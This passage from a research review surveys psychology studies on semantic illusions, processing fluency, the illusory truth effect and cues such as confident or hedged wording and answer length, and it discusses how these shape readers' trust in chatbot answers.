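| Put the critical name in capitals in the question itself | 34% | 25% | Slightly more sensitive, also readier to object |
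| First asked about something that sets the wrong name apart | 42% | 30% | More sensitive, no significant change in readiness to object |

Participants who only had to look for errors correctly labelled 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for those who also had to answer. But they also wrongly labelled 11% of the correct questions as distorted, compared with 5% for the other group. Their higher hit rate mostly reflected a greater willingness to object. The illusion rate barely differed between the groups because those who had to answer could also say "don't know". Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans found a similar trade-off in a Dutch study that Büttner reviews. When they asked for accuracy alone instead of both speed and accuracy, the illusion rate fell from 33% to 18%, but participants raised more false alarms.

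Putting the wrong name in capitals made a small but real difference to sensitivity, though participants still missed a quarter of the errors. Asking a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" just before the one about the Ark helped more. This question doesn't mention Noah or warn of an error, but it reminds the reader what is distinctive about Moses. An earlier remark about Pasteur's work in nineteenth-century France might do the same for the penicillin sentence. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people compare features of a word's meaning rather than whole words, so attention helps most when it is on a feature that doesn't fit.

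### Good-enough reading

Partial matching describes how readers compare a sentence with a stored fact. Fernanda Ferreira and other psycholinguists have a broader account called good-enough processing. As Beucler and colleagues explain it, readers use quick rules of thumb to get a sentence's rough meaning while also analyzing its details more slowly. They often reach the rough meaning first and may stop there.

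Anthony Sanford and colleagues describe shallow processing, in which readers build only a rough representation of what a sentence says. O'Connor, Pancheva and Kaiser note that such theories often draw on semantic illusions. One of these, the Moses illusion, suggests that readers may process a word's meaning less thoroughly when the word closely fits its context.

Barton and Sanford tested the role of context with a question that needs no knowledge of history or scripture: "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" According to Büttner's table, about 60% of people noticed the problem when the question mentioned survivors, but only 17.5% did when it mentioned injured, wounded or maimed people. An injured person is alive, but the word emphasises the injury, which fits a disaster. The type of accident mattered too. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed the problem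 when the question described a plane crash, and 73% to 93% when it described a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings mass death to mind, so a question about burial seems natural.

Extra detail can also make an error harder to notice. When Barton and Sanford added information that was relevant to the place of burial, detection was 49%, compared with 76% when the extra information was irrelevant. Chatbots often surround a claim with accurate, relevant background, which may be useful but may also make readers less likely to examine the one word that is wrong.

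The grammar of a sentence also affects which words readers examine. In a study by Baker and Wagner that Büttner describes, participants read short passages and underlined false information. One sentence claimed that people used rats, rather than leeches, for bloodletting. Participants caught 80% of errors in the main clause of a complex sentence but 69% of those in a subordinate clause, which readers tend to treat as background. So readers may be more likely to miss a chatbot's error in a subordinate clause than in a main clause.

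### Doubts that don't change the answer

Partial matching and good-enough processing both seem to imply that people need a slow second look to catch an error. Beucler and colleagues tested this by asking people to answer each question twice. Participants had five seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for careful thought. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

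In the first experiment, participants caught 20% of the errors under pressure and 36% when they had time to think. On average, 46% of the errors a participant eventually caught were ones they had already caught under pressure. When the researchers then shortened the deadline to four seconds and made the pattern harder to remember, participants caught 13% at first and 34% in the end, and 28% of their eventual catches came on the first attempt. Extra time helps, but some readers catch an error at once, while others miss it even with more time.

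Beucler and colleagues suggest that a distorted question, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", quickly triggers both the familiar answer, "two", and a sense that the name should be Noah, and that people go with the stronger response. A third experiment supported this by comparing "strong" impostors such as Moses with "weak" ones such as Goliath, who has less in common with Noah. Under time pressure, people caught 14% of the strong impostors and 29% of the weak ones. With unlimited time, they caught 30% and 47%.

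The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 72% among people who fell for the illusion under pressure, compared with 90% among those who correctly answered undistorted questions. The second and third experiments showed similar gaps. Fooled readers may therefore have some sense that something is wrong, even if they can't say what.

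This doubt offers little protection, because a reader who is 72% confident has little reason to look anything up. Confidence fell most among people who went on to correct themselves. It fell much less among people who stayed wrong, and in the first experiment this smaller drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out "don't know" answers. The theory also predicts that weak impostors should leave fooled readers with more doubt than strong ones, but their confidence was almost the same (73% and 74%). The evidence that competing responses affect whether people catch an error is therefore stronger than the evidence that they affect how confident people feel when they miss one. The experiments measured confidence only in single answers, so they don't show whether such faint doubt makes anyone trust a source less.

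### Rare errors and clean text

Half of the main questions were distorted in both Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments and those of Kamas and colleagues, but errors are usually much rarer in everyday reading. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how common errors were and found that participants caught them more often when there were more of them. People who have just found several errors have good reason to look for another, but the higher detection rate may also partly reflect a greater readiness to object, as higher rates often did in Kamas and colleagues' experiments.

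If the same holds for AI-generated text, readers will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 statements and its users catch half of them. A better version makes five errors, and its users, who are now less alert, catch 30% of them. They miss only 3.5 errors per 100 statements instead of ten, but they also notice only 1.5 instead of ten. Noticed errors fall by 85% while actual errors fall by 75%, so the system seems to have improved more than it has. These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in real use could be quite different.

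Typos and missing words, which are rare in AI-generated text, may not help readers notice factual errors, even if they suggest that the author was careless. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether they help in three studies by adding a typo or leaving out a word in questions like the one about Moses. The added mistake seemed to distract people from the wrong name, and the researchers found no clear evidence that noticing it made people read more deeply. They suggest that shallow processing may be the default.

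This result is mildly reassuring about text without surface mistakes. The absence of typos doesn't seem to make readers less likely to notice a wrong name, and may make them slightly more likely to, because there is less to distract them. But the studies don't show that polished text is harmless. A whole document full of typos, unlike a typo in one question, might make readers doubt the author and start checking facts. Some kinds of reading difficulty may also help people notice errors. A hard-to-read font reduced the illusion in Song and Schwarz's *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008), though it also made people worse at answering undistorted questions.

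### How missed errors enter memory

A missed error can change what the reader later believes. Kamas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first answered questions about the Ark and similar topics, then took a test of the same facts. People gave the wrong name on the test 13.8% of the time if the earlier question had contained it, compared with 2.7% if the question had contained the right name and 3.3% if it had contained neither. For the questions where people most often missed the wrong name, the rate after seeing it was 21.5%. This suggests that people who had read about Moses and the Ark were more likely to say minutes later that Moses took the animals.

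Kamas and colleagues attribute this to partial matching. "Moses" already has links to the Ark story, and reading the two together strengthens those links but not the story's links to "Noah," the correct name. The researchers expect the effect to fade with time.

Bottoms and colleagues also found that failing to catch an error made people more likely to use it in later answers, and that prior knowledge did not protect them. When researchers measure the illusion, they usually test knowledge after the distorted questions and leave out any fact that a participant gets wrong. But some of those participants may have known the fact until the distorted question interfered with it. Leaving out those facts would discard some of the strongest illusions, so Bottoms and colleagues think typical analyses underestimate the effect.

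The consequences could be worse for someone who uses a chatbot regularly. A reader who misses the Pasteur error today may check another answer against their own memory tomorrow. If the first answer has altered that memory, a second answer with the same error will seem to match what the reader already knew, and a correct answer that names Fleming might look suspicious. The experiments tested memory only over short periods, so they don't show how often this happens over days or weeks.

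### From trivia questions to AI-generated text

Most of these experiments used short trivia questions, and their illusion rates may not carry over to longer text. Büttner had people rate illusion sentences and sentences from real written sources, and found that the two differed on several important dimensions. Büttner also found that questions produced more illusions than statements that participants had to verify. People who are asked a question are busy looking for the answer, but chatbot users mostly read statements, so they may miss fewer errors. On the other hand, they may miss more because the participants usually knew that some of the questions were distorted, and errors were far more common than in most AI-generated text. The rate for ordinary readers could therefore be higher or lower than the roughly 50% in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first two experiments.

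A more basic limit is that a semantic illusion requires the reader to know the right answer. Many errors in AI-generated text concern things the reader never knew, such as a stranger's birthday or the title of an obscure dissertation. Partial matching can't explain why people accept these errors, because readers have no stored fact that conflicts with the sentence and so couldn't detect the error even by reading carefully.

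Readers can miss the same error for different reasons. Some of those who accepted subtly wrong answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment may have known the right answer but failed to use it, as in the Moses illusion, while others didn't know it. Telling these groups apart requires testing separately what each reader knows, preferably before they see the error.

To catch an error about when Pasteur lived, a reader who knows his dates may need only a reminder of them, but a reader who doesn't has to look them up. Experts are less likely to overlook errors that contradict what they know when they read in their own field. Outside it, they may miss an error because they don't know the correct fact.

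## How ease of reading becomes a reason to believe

Readers who don't know the correct fact decide whether to believe a sentence partly by how easy it was to take in, which is its processing fluency. Psychologists call this ease a metacognitive experience because it is a feeling about one's own thinking, not about the subject. Few readers notice it as a feeling, but a sentence that takes no effort to understand seems slightly more likely to be true than one that takes a moment's effort.

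A statement can be easy to process for many reasons. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, distinguish three kinds of fluency. Clear print makes a statement easier to see (perceptual fluency), some statements come to mind more readily than others (retrieval fluency), and related ideas nearby make a statement's meaning easier to grasp (conceptual fluency). A paragraph about bacteria and culture dishes, for example, prepares the reader for the word "penicillin". Wording seems to matter too. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) lists studies in which people rated rhyming statements as truer than non-rhyming ones, and concretely worded statements as truer than abstract ones.

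These causes produce much the same feeling, so a reader can mistake the ease that comes from a clear font for a sign that the statement fits what they know. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) explain in *The Trajectory of Truth* that people may correct for this when the cause is obvious. For example, someone who realises that a claim sounds familiar only because they read it two minutes ago can discount the familiarity. A chatbot's answer usually contains nothing to make readers think about why it feels easy to read.

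### Easy colours and hard colours

To isolate the effect of reading ease on belief, Reber and Schwarz made statements easier or harder to read by changing only their colour (*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, 1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. On a white screen, some appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often than that.

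The colour of the text has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the difference probably came from the ease of reading. The meanings of the colours themselves don't seem to explain it. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes a finding that people associate green with "true" and red with "false" when the two colours appear together. Reber and Schwarz had put red in the easy group and green in the hard one, so that association would have worked against their result.

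The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies that varied the contrast between text and background. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the change did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true. Aktepe and Heck also expected a statement to seem truer when it was unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones, as a 2008 experiment had found, but it did not. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the influence of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

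### The illusory truth effect

The evidence for repetition is much stronger. In a typical experiment, people first see trivia statements that are hard to judge, and perhaps rate how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, though seeing a statement in an experiment is no evidence that it is true. The most common explanation for this "illusory truth effect" is that the first encounter makes the second easier to process.

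A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect of repetition on belief at 0.39 standard deviations when researchers compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and at about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. These estimates could be too high if journals mostly publish positive results, and a later review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results.

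In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies tended to report larger effects, and corrected for this. After the correction, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would rank above about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

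Henderson and her colleagues' study is less open to publication bias because it was a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. Participants rated trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). Across 567 people, new statements averaged 4.14 and repeated ones 4.52. The effect was present immediately and after a day, a week and a month, though it shrank as the delay grew. The 0.38-point difference moves people from near the middle of the scale a little further towards "true". That is hardly enough to turn disbelief into belief, but it could still stop someone from looking a claim up.

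Chatbot users can encounter the same claim repeatedly in two ways. A chatbot may state a claim and then restate it in a summary or a follow-up answer. The wording will usually change, but Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repeating a claim exactly and repeating its gist. Only 16 of their 366 effect sizes concerned the gist, however. The reader may also have met the error before using the chatbot. For example, the idea that Napoleon was tiny is familiar from jokes and cartoons, which makes it easier to believe when a chatbot repeats it. An invented birthday for an obscure botanist lacks that familiarity, at least on first reading. This suggests that repetition adds most to the credibility of errors that a model has picked up from popular belief, and little to the credibility of errors that it makes up by guessing.

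The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see the statements. It was 0.47 when they only read them and 0.42 when they did an irrelevant task, but 0.10 when they had to judge whether each one was true. Judging may bring relevant knowledge to mind, so that ease has less influence on the later rating. This protection seems to fade after about two days. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer to get an essay written is probably closer to the first two groups than to the third.

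Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts (0.46 and 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant). Readers seem to become more willing to accept whatever they have seen before (a change in the criterion, c), with no change in how well they tell true statements from false ones (sensitivity, d′). If nearly everything they read is correct, this willingness leads them into few errors.

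### Is ease the whole explanation?

Some findings are hard to explain by ease alone. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom that Mikell and Powell discuss, people first saw a statement and later judged one that contradicted it. They responded to the contradiction faster than to a new statement, which suggests that it was easier to process. But they rated it as less true, although ease alone should have made it seem truer.

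According to a rival explanation, the referential theory, people judge a statement by how well it fits what they have in memory. Reading a statement strengthens the links between its ideas, so the same statement fits better the next time and a contradictory one fits worse. Ease could still play a role under this theory, since a statement that fits existing links is also easier to process.

In three preregistered experiments with 1,020 participants, Mikell and Powell found that reading a statement affected how true people rated other statements that it implied or ruled out. For example, the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003 rules out the false statement that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. The two share few words, and a reader sees the conflict only by working out that Columbia had a crew who would have died.

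Even a weak belief in a false claim is more serious than a feeling of familiarity with it. Familiarity can help the claim only when the reader meets it again, but belief can also make a correct statement on a related subject look wrong. The experiments warned people that the statements might be false, whereas a chatbot presents its statements as answers, so exposure could affect belief more outside the laboratory.

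### Does knowledge protect readers?

Repetition makes people more likely to believe false statements, even when they have the knowledge to reject them. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* by including statements about well-known facts and checking afterwards what each participant knew. Psychologists had long assumed that ease influences only judgements about things people don't know. The effect is a form of knowledge neglect, like the Moses illusion, but readers fail to use what they know because the statement feels easy, not because a wrong word resembles the right one, as in partial matching.

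The researchers then compared two models of what happens when someone judges a statement. Both use three probabilities: K, that the reader finds the relevant fact in memory; F, that the reader accepts the statement because it feels easy; and G, that a reader with nothing else to go on guesses "true". In the knowledge-first model, ease matters only if the search of memory fails. In the ease-first model, the reader searches memory only if ease hasn't already settled the matter. The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

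knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader has an 80% chance of finding the relevant fact and guesses "true" half the time, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Chance of judging the statement true | Knowledge first: new | Knowledge first: repeated | Ease first: new | Ease first: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
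| True statement | 91% | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| False statement | 11% | 13% | 19% | 37% |
| Difference between them | 80 points | 80 points | 72 points | 56 points |

If the reader has no relevant knowledge, both models predict that repetition raises acceptance from 55% to 65% for true and false statements alike. They disagree about false statements that the reader knows enough to reject. In the ease-first model, repetition nearly doubles acceptance of these errors and hardly affects true statements, which readers mostly accept anyway. Schmidt and Heck (2024) draw a similar contrast, in which the knowledge-first model implies a shift in response bias among people who lack the knowledge, and the ease-first model implies a reduced ability to tell true statements from false ones.

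Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the ease-first model. Several later studies also found that repetition affects belief in statements people know to be false, including one with children and one that used facts almost everyone knows. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that the comparison of models was unfair. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people are equally good at using their knowledge to confirm true statements and to reject false ones. Rejecting is probably harder, because a false statement is a worse reminder of the relevant fact, and the reader also has to work out that the statement conflicts with that fact. Once the researchers allowed for this, the two models fitted the earlier data about equally well.

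They then collected new data from 324 people in two experiments. The first included plainly implausible false statements, because the models differ most on these. If K is 1 in the example above, the knowledge-first model predicts that nobody accepts the false statement, however often they see it, while the ease-first model predicts that acceptance rises from 10% to 30%. The new data clearly supported the knowledge-first model.

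The dispute has limited bearing on fluent, plausible errors, because both sides accept that ease of reading sways readers who can't recall the relevant fact. In the newer model, this happens more often with false statements than with true ones. Firm knowledge probably protects a reader who is told that Napoleon was seven feet tall, but someone who only half remembers his height has much less protection against the claim that he was 5 feet 4 inches.

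### Why people take ease as a sign of truth

Believing a statement because it was easy to read could be a habit learned from experience, though it may seem irrational. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. If so, people who find that easy statements are usually false should learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

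Three experiments tested whether people can learn to associate ease of processing with falsehood. The first replicated the usual effect, with participants judging statements in high-contrast colours, which are easier to read, true more often than statements in low-contrast colours. In the second, participants first saw easy statements that tended to be false and hard ones that tended to be true. Afterwards, they judged new easy statements true less often than hard ones. In the third, participants again learned from colour contrast that ease went with falsehood, but then judged statements that were easy because they had seen them before. The reversal still occurred, which suggests that they had learned something about ease in general and not just about colours.

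Silva and colleagues (2016) later qualified that last result in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*. They found that people had more trouble learning to distrust repetition than easy-to-read colours. When the researchers varied colour and repetition independently, what people had learned about colour did not carry over to repetition. People may learn separately about different sources of ease, or they may be slower to stop trusting repetition because they have much more experience of it as a sign of truth.

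When a claim comes from people, its ease of reading can be evidence that it is true. Mikell and Powell point out that communication depends on a general assumption that speakers try to tell the truth. A familiar claim has probably been made before, which is some evidence for it. A birthday has one correct date and many wrong ones, so people who report it independently are more likely to agree on the correct date. Wording can also be informative, which is why Magnus discusses style as one test of a source.

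Ease of reading loses its value as a cue when every text is polished, as a calculation with illustrative percentages shows. Suppose 80% of the statements from each of two sources are true. The first source is a mixed group of human writers, whose true statements are easy to read more often than their false ones. The second is a chatbot that writes everything equally well.

| | Human writers | Chatbot |
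|---|---|---|
| Share of true statements that are easy to read | 80% | 98% |
| Share of false statements that are easy to read | 40% | 98% |
| Chance that an easy statement is true | 89% | 80% |
| Chance that a hard statement is true | 57% | 80% |

A reader is right to be more confident in the human writers' statements when they are easy to read, and should check the ones that are hard. But ease of reading doesn't help the reader tell which of the chatbot's statements are true. A reader who judges them by ease anyway will be 89% confident in statements that are true 80% of the time.

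The size of this mistake depends on how reliable the chatbot is. The same habit would raise confidence only from 95% to about 97% for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, but from 50% to 67% for one that is right half the time. The habit therefore does most damage on the kinds of question that a model gets wrong most often. Readers also lose a warning sign, because clumsy writing used to prompt them to check some false statements, and the chatbot's false statements aren't clumsily written.

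An AI-generated sentence may be easy to read because it agrees with what the reader already knows, and that is a reason to believe it. But good wording makes other sentences feel similarly easy, and readers have trouble telling the two causes apart.

### Can users unlearn the habit?

Within one experiment, Unkelbach's participants reversed the habit of treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. They could do this because the learning phase contained both easy and hard statements, so they could see which kind tended to be true. Regular chatbot users lack that comparison, because nearly everything in a chatbot's answers is easy to read. They can learn at most that easy statements are sometimes false, which is a reason to trust the whole system less but doesn't help them find the errors.

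Learning also depends on finding out which statements were false. A user who misses an error comes away thinking that one more easy-to-read statement was true. The habit of trusting text that is easy to read, which began as a reasonable response to human writers, could therefore survive years of AI use or even grow stronger.

On the other hand, constant polish may weaken the feeling of ease. Mikell and Powell note that a statement is easy or hard only in comparison with something else. Most experiments provide that contrast by giving each participant a mixture of repeated and new statements, or of clear and faint ones. Some studies have found smaller effects when one group sees the repeated statements and another sees the new ones. Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.17 for such designs, compared with 0.38 for the usual ones. But the lower estimate came from only five effect sizes,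 its margin of error ran from −0.28 to 0.61, and the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant.

Someone who reads little except AI-generated text is in a similar position to a participant who sees only easy statements. Each sentence is about as easy as the last, so none stands out. The difference is much greater for someone who turns to a chatbot after half an hour of badly written forum posts. If the comparison matters as much as the theory implies, ease of reading would favour AI systems most when people use them alongside worse-written sources. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of an unexpected change in visual contrast, which is a reason to doubt this, at least where the ease is visual.

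### Do hard-to-read fonts make people more careful?

People might scrutinize text more when it is harder to read. The closest test of this for factual errors is Song and Schwarz's experiment on the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark without noticing that it should say Noah. A hard-to-read font reduced the illusion, but people also did worse on undistorted questions. The font may therefore have made them more suspicious or less sure of everything, without helping them tell distorted questions from sound ones.

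The psychologist Adam Alter has argued that difficulty can trigger careful thought. Antes and colleagues summarise research in which people who saw questions in hard-to-read fonts were more likely to reconsider their first, intuitive answer, and so answered more accurately. Later studies raised doubts about how robust this effect is, and suggest that any benefit may come from novelty, because unusual-looking text attracts attention, rather than from the difficulty itself.

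If difficulty itself makes people think, a chatbot that always used an awkward font would keep its users alert, though reading would be slower and more tiring. If the effect comes from novelty, it would fade once users got used to the font. Typos distracted readers in Hsu and Kaiser's studies, which is another reason not to expect much benefit from making text harder to read.

### Clear print and good prose

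The colour experiments changed how easily people could see the words, but a chatbot differs from other sources mainly in how it puts words together. A badly written web page can be just as legible as a well-written one. In a review, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguish variables that affect perception, such as how long a statement stays on the screen, from variables that affect how quickly and accurately people identify its meaning. Good prose mostly belongs to the second group, so results about colour and fonts apply to it only if ease has the same effect whatever its source. There is reason to doubt this, because colour contrast has a smaller effect (about 0.13, if it exists) than repetition (0.37), but repetition may simply make a statement easier to process by a larger amount.

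There is less evidence that wording itself affects belief. Studies of rhyme and concrete language come closest to testing this, but they change something narrower than the general quality of a text. In a doctoral thesis that includes a preregistered replication of the work on concrete wording, Henderson concludes that more rigorous methods give a different picture of truth effects than the existing literature does. Concrete wording can also change what a statement means, so a difference in belief might come from the content rather than from ease of reading.

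Bad prose can reduce trust, as the clumsy translation did in Martindale and Carpuat's experiment. Participants could see that the system had handled the language badly and could reasonably infer that it might have got the meaning wrong too, so the drop in trust is hard to attribute to a faint feeling of effort while reading. Fluent text can still be wrong, so fluency doesn't justify inferring that the meaning is right.

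Good prose could therefore affect trust in two ways. It may make a text slightly more believable by making it easier to read, and it removes the visible faults from which a reader would infer incompetence. The second effect is probably more important, since the drop in the translation experiment was large and the effects of ease are small. It also depends on what readers consciously infer about the source from a well-written answer, and they make similar inferences from features that have little to do with ease. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

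## Tone, length, layout and citations as signs of quality

A credibility cue is a surface feature that readers use as a sign that content is true. Tone, length, layout and citations can act as cues in an AI answer, but each is useful only if it differs between right and wrong answers. A confident tone, for example, helps readers only if the model is right more often when it sounds confident.

### Confident and hedged wording

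*Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how wording affects reliance when people have almost nothing else to go on. In a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin, 25 participants each saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of Marvin's replies, such as "I'm certain it's…" or "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later.

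Participants relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones, which expressed doubt, about 10% of the time. They also relied on plain openings such as "The answer is…" nearly 90% of the time, so they seem to have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. Models usually produced plain statements. When the researchers gave exam questions to nine models from 2023 without asking for a confidence level, only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt.

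These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of tone in ordinary use, because hiding the answer left people with little else to judge. Three more groups of 25 people saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether the answer was right. For one group, confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong. After about 20 rounds, these participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the hedged ones.

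For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the last 30 rounds, when his wording again matched his accuracy, they scored 86%. A third group, which had seen five correct but hedged answers early on, scored 98% in those later rounds. Early overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage than early underconfidence. The groups were small. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to filter out spammers, so the results may overstate how easily people learn to use hedges.

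The effect of a phrase also depends on how the system usually talks. In a follow-up, *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played with two agents, one that usually sounded certain and one that usually sounded unsure. Both also used moderate phrases such as "I believe it's…". People relied on these phrases significantly less when they came from the agent that usually sounded certain, perhaps because the phrases seemed like doubt by comparison. Another experiment added friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an agent's replies. The greetings contained no information about the answer, and they raised reliance by only about 1.7% on average.

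### When a hedge carries information

A hedge helps readers find errors only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and its users rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in the Marvin experiment. The table compares three ways of hedging.

| Where the model hedges | Wrong answers relied on | Correct answers relied on | Share of relied-on answers that are correct |
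|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80% |
| On 20 answers chosen at random | 14.8 of 20 | 59.2 of 80 | 80% |
| On 15 wrong and 5 correct answers | 6 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 92% |

Random hedging makes users more cautious, so they accept fewer errors, but they also reject more correct answers and their sensitivity (d′) stays at zero. Hedging that tracks the model's uncertainty raises d′ to about 1.6. The hedges could be worded identically in both cases, so a reader can't tell from one answer which kind it contains.

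When Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The wording was therefore informative, but someone who relied on every confident answer would have been wrong nearly half the time.

Newer models did better, but their wording was still a weak sign of accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models express confidence while answering exam questions in five languages. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. It was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it didn't, and the Llama models showed no significant difference.

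Rathi and colleagues also tested how bilingual people respond to hedges in different languages. The study had 45 participants each for French, German and Japanese, and all of them did half of a trivia task in English. Hedging is more customary in Japanese, and 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in that language were hedges. But people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Readers may learn to ignore hedges that speakers often use out of politeness or habit. Users of a chatbot that adds "I think" to everything could learn to ignore its hedges too.

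The participants also relied on confident wording more in Japanese (79%) than in English (66%). Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong. They estimated that such an answer had an 11.7% chance of being both wrong and relied on in Japanese, compared with 7.5% in English. These estimates are rough because they assume that error rates on exam questions also apply to the trivia questions.

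A model's wording can also depend on things other than its uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which models hedged too little, used hedging words inconsistently, and were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A worried patient might therefore get less information about uncertainty than a calm one. In one study, additional training made models' hedges match their uncertainty more closely, which suggests the problem is at least partly fixable.

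Ordinary training can discourage hedging. Kaitlyn Zhou's team tested a publicly available RLHF reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data behind the model, people showed a similar but much weaker dislike of hedges and no preference for explicit certainty. Training on such scores would therefore favour plain statements, which participants trusted about as much as openly confident ones.

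Colours can express uncertainty too. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults, using text from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Some participants saw low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, while others also saw high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust in the whole answer, though the orange-only version lowered it more. The experiment did not test whether highlighting helped people pick out false statements.

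### Length and explanations

An explanation makes an answer longer and seems to give readers a way to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time, suggested an answer to each. The researchers varied whether Theta added a paragraph of explanation and whether it added links to sources.

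When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also cut the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The explanations seem to have satisfied people whether or not the answer was correct.

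Explanations can still expose an error when they contain something readers can check. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this, but people agreed with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and only on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

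In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at length. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, each 42 to 150 words long. In seven, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

| Length of the output | Wrong outputs recognised as wrong (95% confidence interval) | Correct outputs accepted |
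|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

A medium length might give readers enough detail to find a mismatch without tiring them, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers sorted the outputs into three length groups afterwards, with an average of just over two wrong outputs per group (seven in total). One or two easy questions could have produced the peak at medium length. A stronger test would compare short, medium and long versions of the same wrong answer.

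People seem to prefer longer answers when they compare two and vote for the better one. *SciArena* (2025) compares the strength of this preference on several public voting sites, using a coefficient that would be zero if there were no preference. The coefficient was 0.33 on Search Arena, which tests AI search systems, 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, and 0.14 on SciArena, which is for questions about scientific literature. Longer answers may deserve some of these votes because they cover more, but they may also be more likely to contain a mistake. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has about a 45% chance.

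### Layout

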